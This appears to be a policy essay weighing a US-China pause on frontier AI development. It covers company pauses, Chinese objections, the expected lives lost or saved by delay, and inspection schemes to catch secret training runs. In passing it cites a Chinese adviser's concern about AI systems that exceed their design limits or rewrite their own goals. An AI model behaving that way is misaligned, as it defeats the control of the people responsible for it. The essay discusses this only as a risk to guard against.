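OpenAI says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that the company has been making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. This supports the claim that restraint is easier when others share it. But OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed work while competitors were free to continue, so a company can hold back alone for a few weeks. Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic, whose shares rose by more than 10 per cent on the day of the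 announcement, though they had fallen the week before.

A private agreement to slow down might also break competition law. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Amodei prefers legislation. His proposals would let the US government halt dangerous models and stop companies from using a new model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days.

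The American and Chinese governments have been less willing to slow down. Trump was sceptical when Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, and the White House's later accord with AI companies relies on voluntary checks. The Business Times reports that the Democrats' midterm victories made safety legislation more likely. Meanwhile, lawmakers were negotiating over whether to add three bills to a defence bill that had to pass by the end of the year. Amodei supports all three, which would restrict exports of chips and other technology.

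Beijing objected to that combination of restraint and restrictions. In his September essay, Amodei had asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called his warning fearmongering. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry also criticized the essay. A country has little reason to join a slowdown that would keep it in second place, so China's refusal of this plan is weak evidence that it would refuse a more equal one.

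The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that senior Chinese specialists at a forum in Hong Kong also rejected a general slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". But he would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, a concern close to Amodei's. Another speaker, Gong Ke, wanted to require companies to report incidents. The panellists thought the two countries could cooperate through their new dialogue, though its status was unclear.

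### The price of waiting

If superintelligence could save 31 million lives a year, or about 0.37 per cent of the world's people, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points to save more lives than it loses.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment research. Suppose a two-year delay halved the risk. If the risk started at 10 per cent, the delay would save 415 million expected lives and lose 62 million. If it started at 1 per cent, the delay would save only about 42 million and lose the same 62 million. Someone who thinks the danger is small and the benefits are near can therefore reasonably oppose even a short delay, unless later generations count for a lot.

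Amodei has a personal reason to take the harm from delay seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The safer tools that Aguirre recommends might provide some of those cures in the meantime.

Unlike safety research, ratification by other countries' parliaments does not make a system easier to control. Researchers could keep working while the parliaments debated, but if they solved the safety problem first, further delay would postpone the system's benefits without making it safer. A long delay could also increase the number of countries able to build superintelligence, as chips became cheaper and knowledge spread. With ten legislatures instead of five, each still wrong 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one would approve a harmful project is 65 per cent.

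### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A joint pause with inspections would be the best test of whether rivals can wait for each other. American and Chinese laboratories could stop their largest training runs for three months while inspectors from both countries checked chips and electricity use. If neither side cheated, the argument that a country can't wait because its rivals won't would look weaker. The result would be less informative about a ten-year pause, because the temptation to cheat might grow.

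If one country secretly continued development during a pause and the others found out only much later, that would be strong evidence for the rival-state argument. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a country that continued while others paused "could inherit the lead". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that a pause would need the United States, China and effective verification. If inspectors caught the cheating quickly, both sides could cite it as support, because it would show that countries cheat and that others can catch them.

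Governments could measure their chances of catching a cheat before anyone cheats. By prior agreement, each country could hide some harmless practice runs and count how many the other's inspectors found. If inspectors had a 20 per cent chance of finding a run in any month, they would find 93 per cent of runs that lasted a year but only 49 per cent of those that lasted three months. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has since recommended that Washington use its AI talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

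Evaluators could also report how much Anthropic's six weeks improved its safety measures, and whether its competitors used the time to get ahead. Several national institutes could test the same model without seeing one another's results, to find out whether more parliaments would catch more mistakes. If they all missed a flaw that emerged later, adding more countries to the vote would offer less protection than supporters hope.
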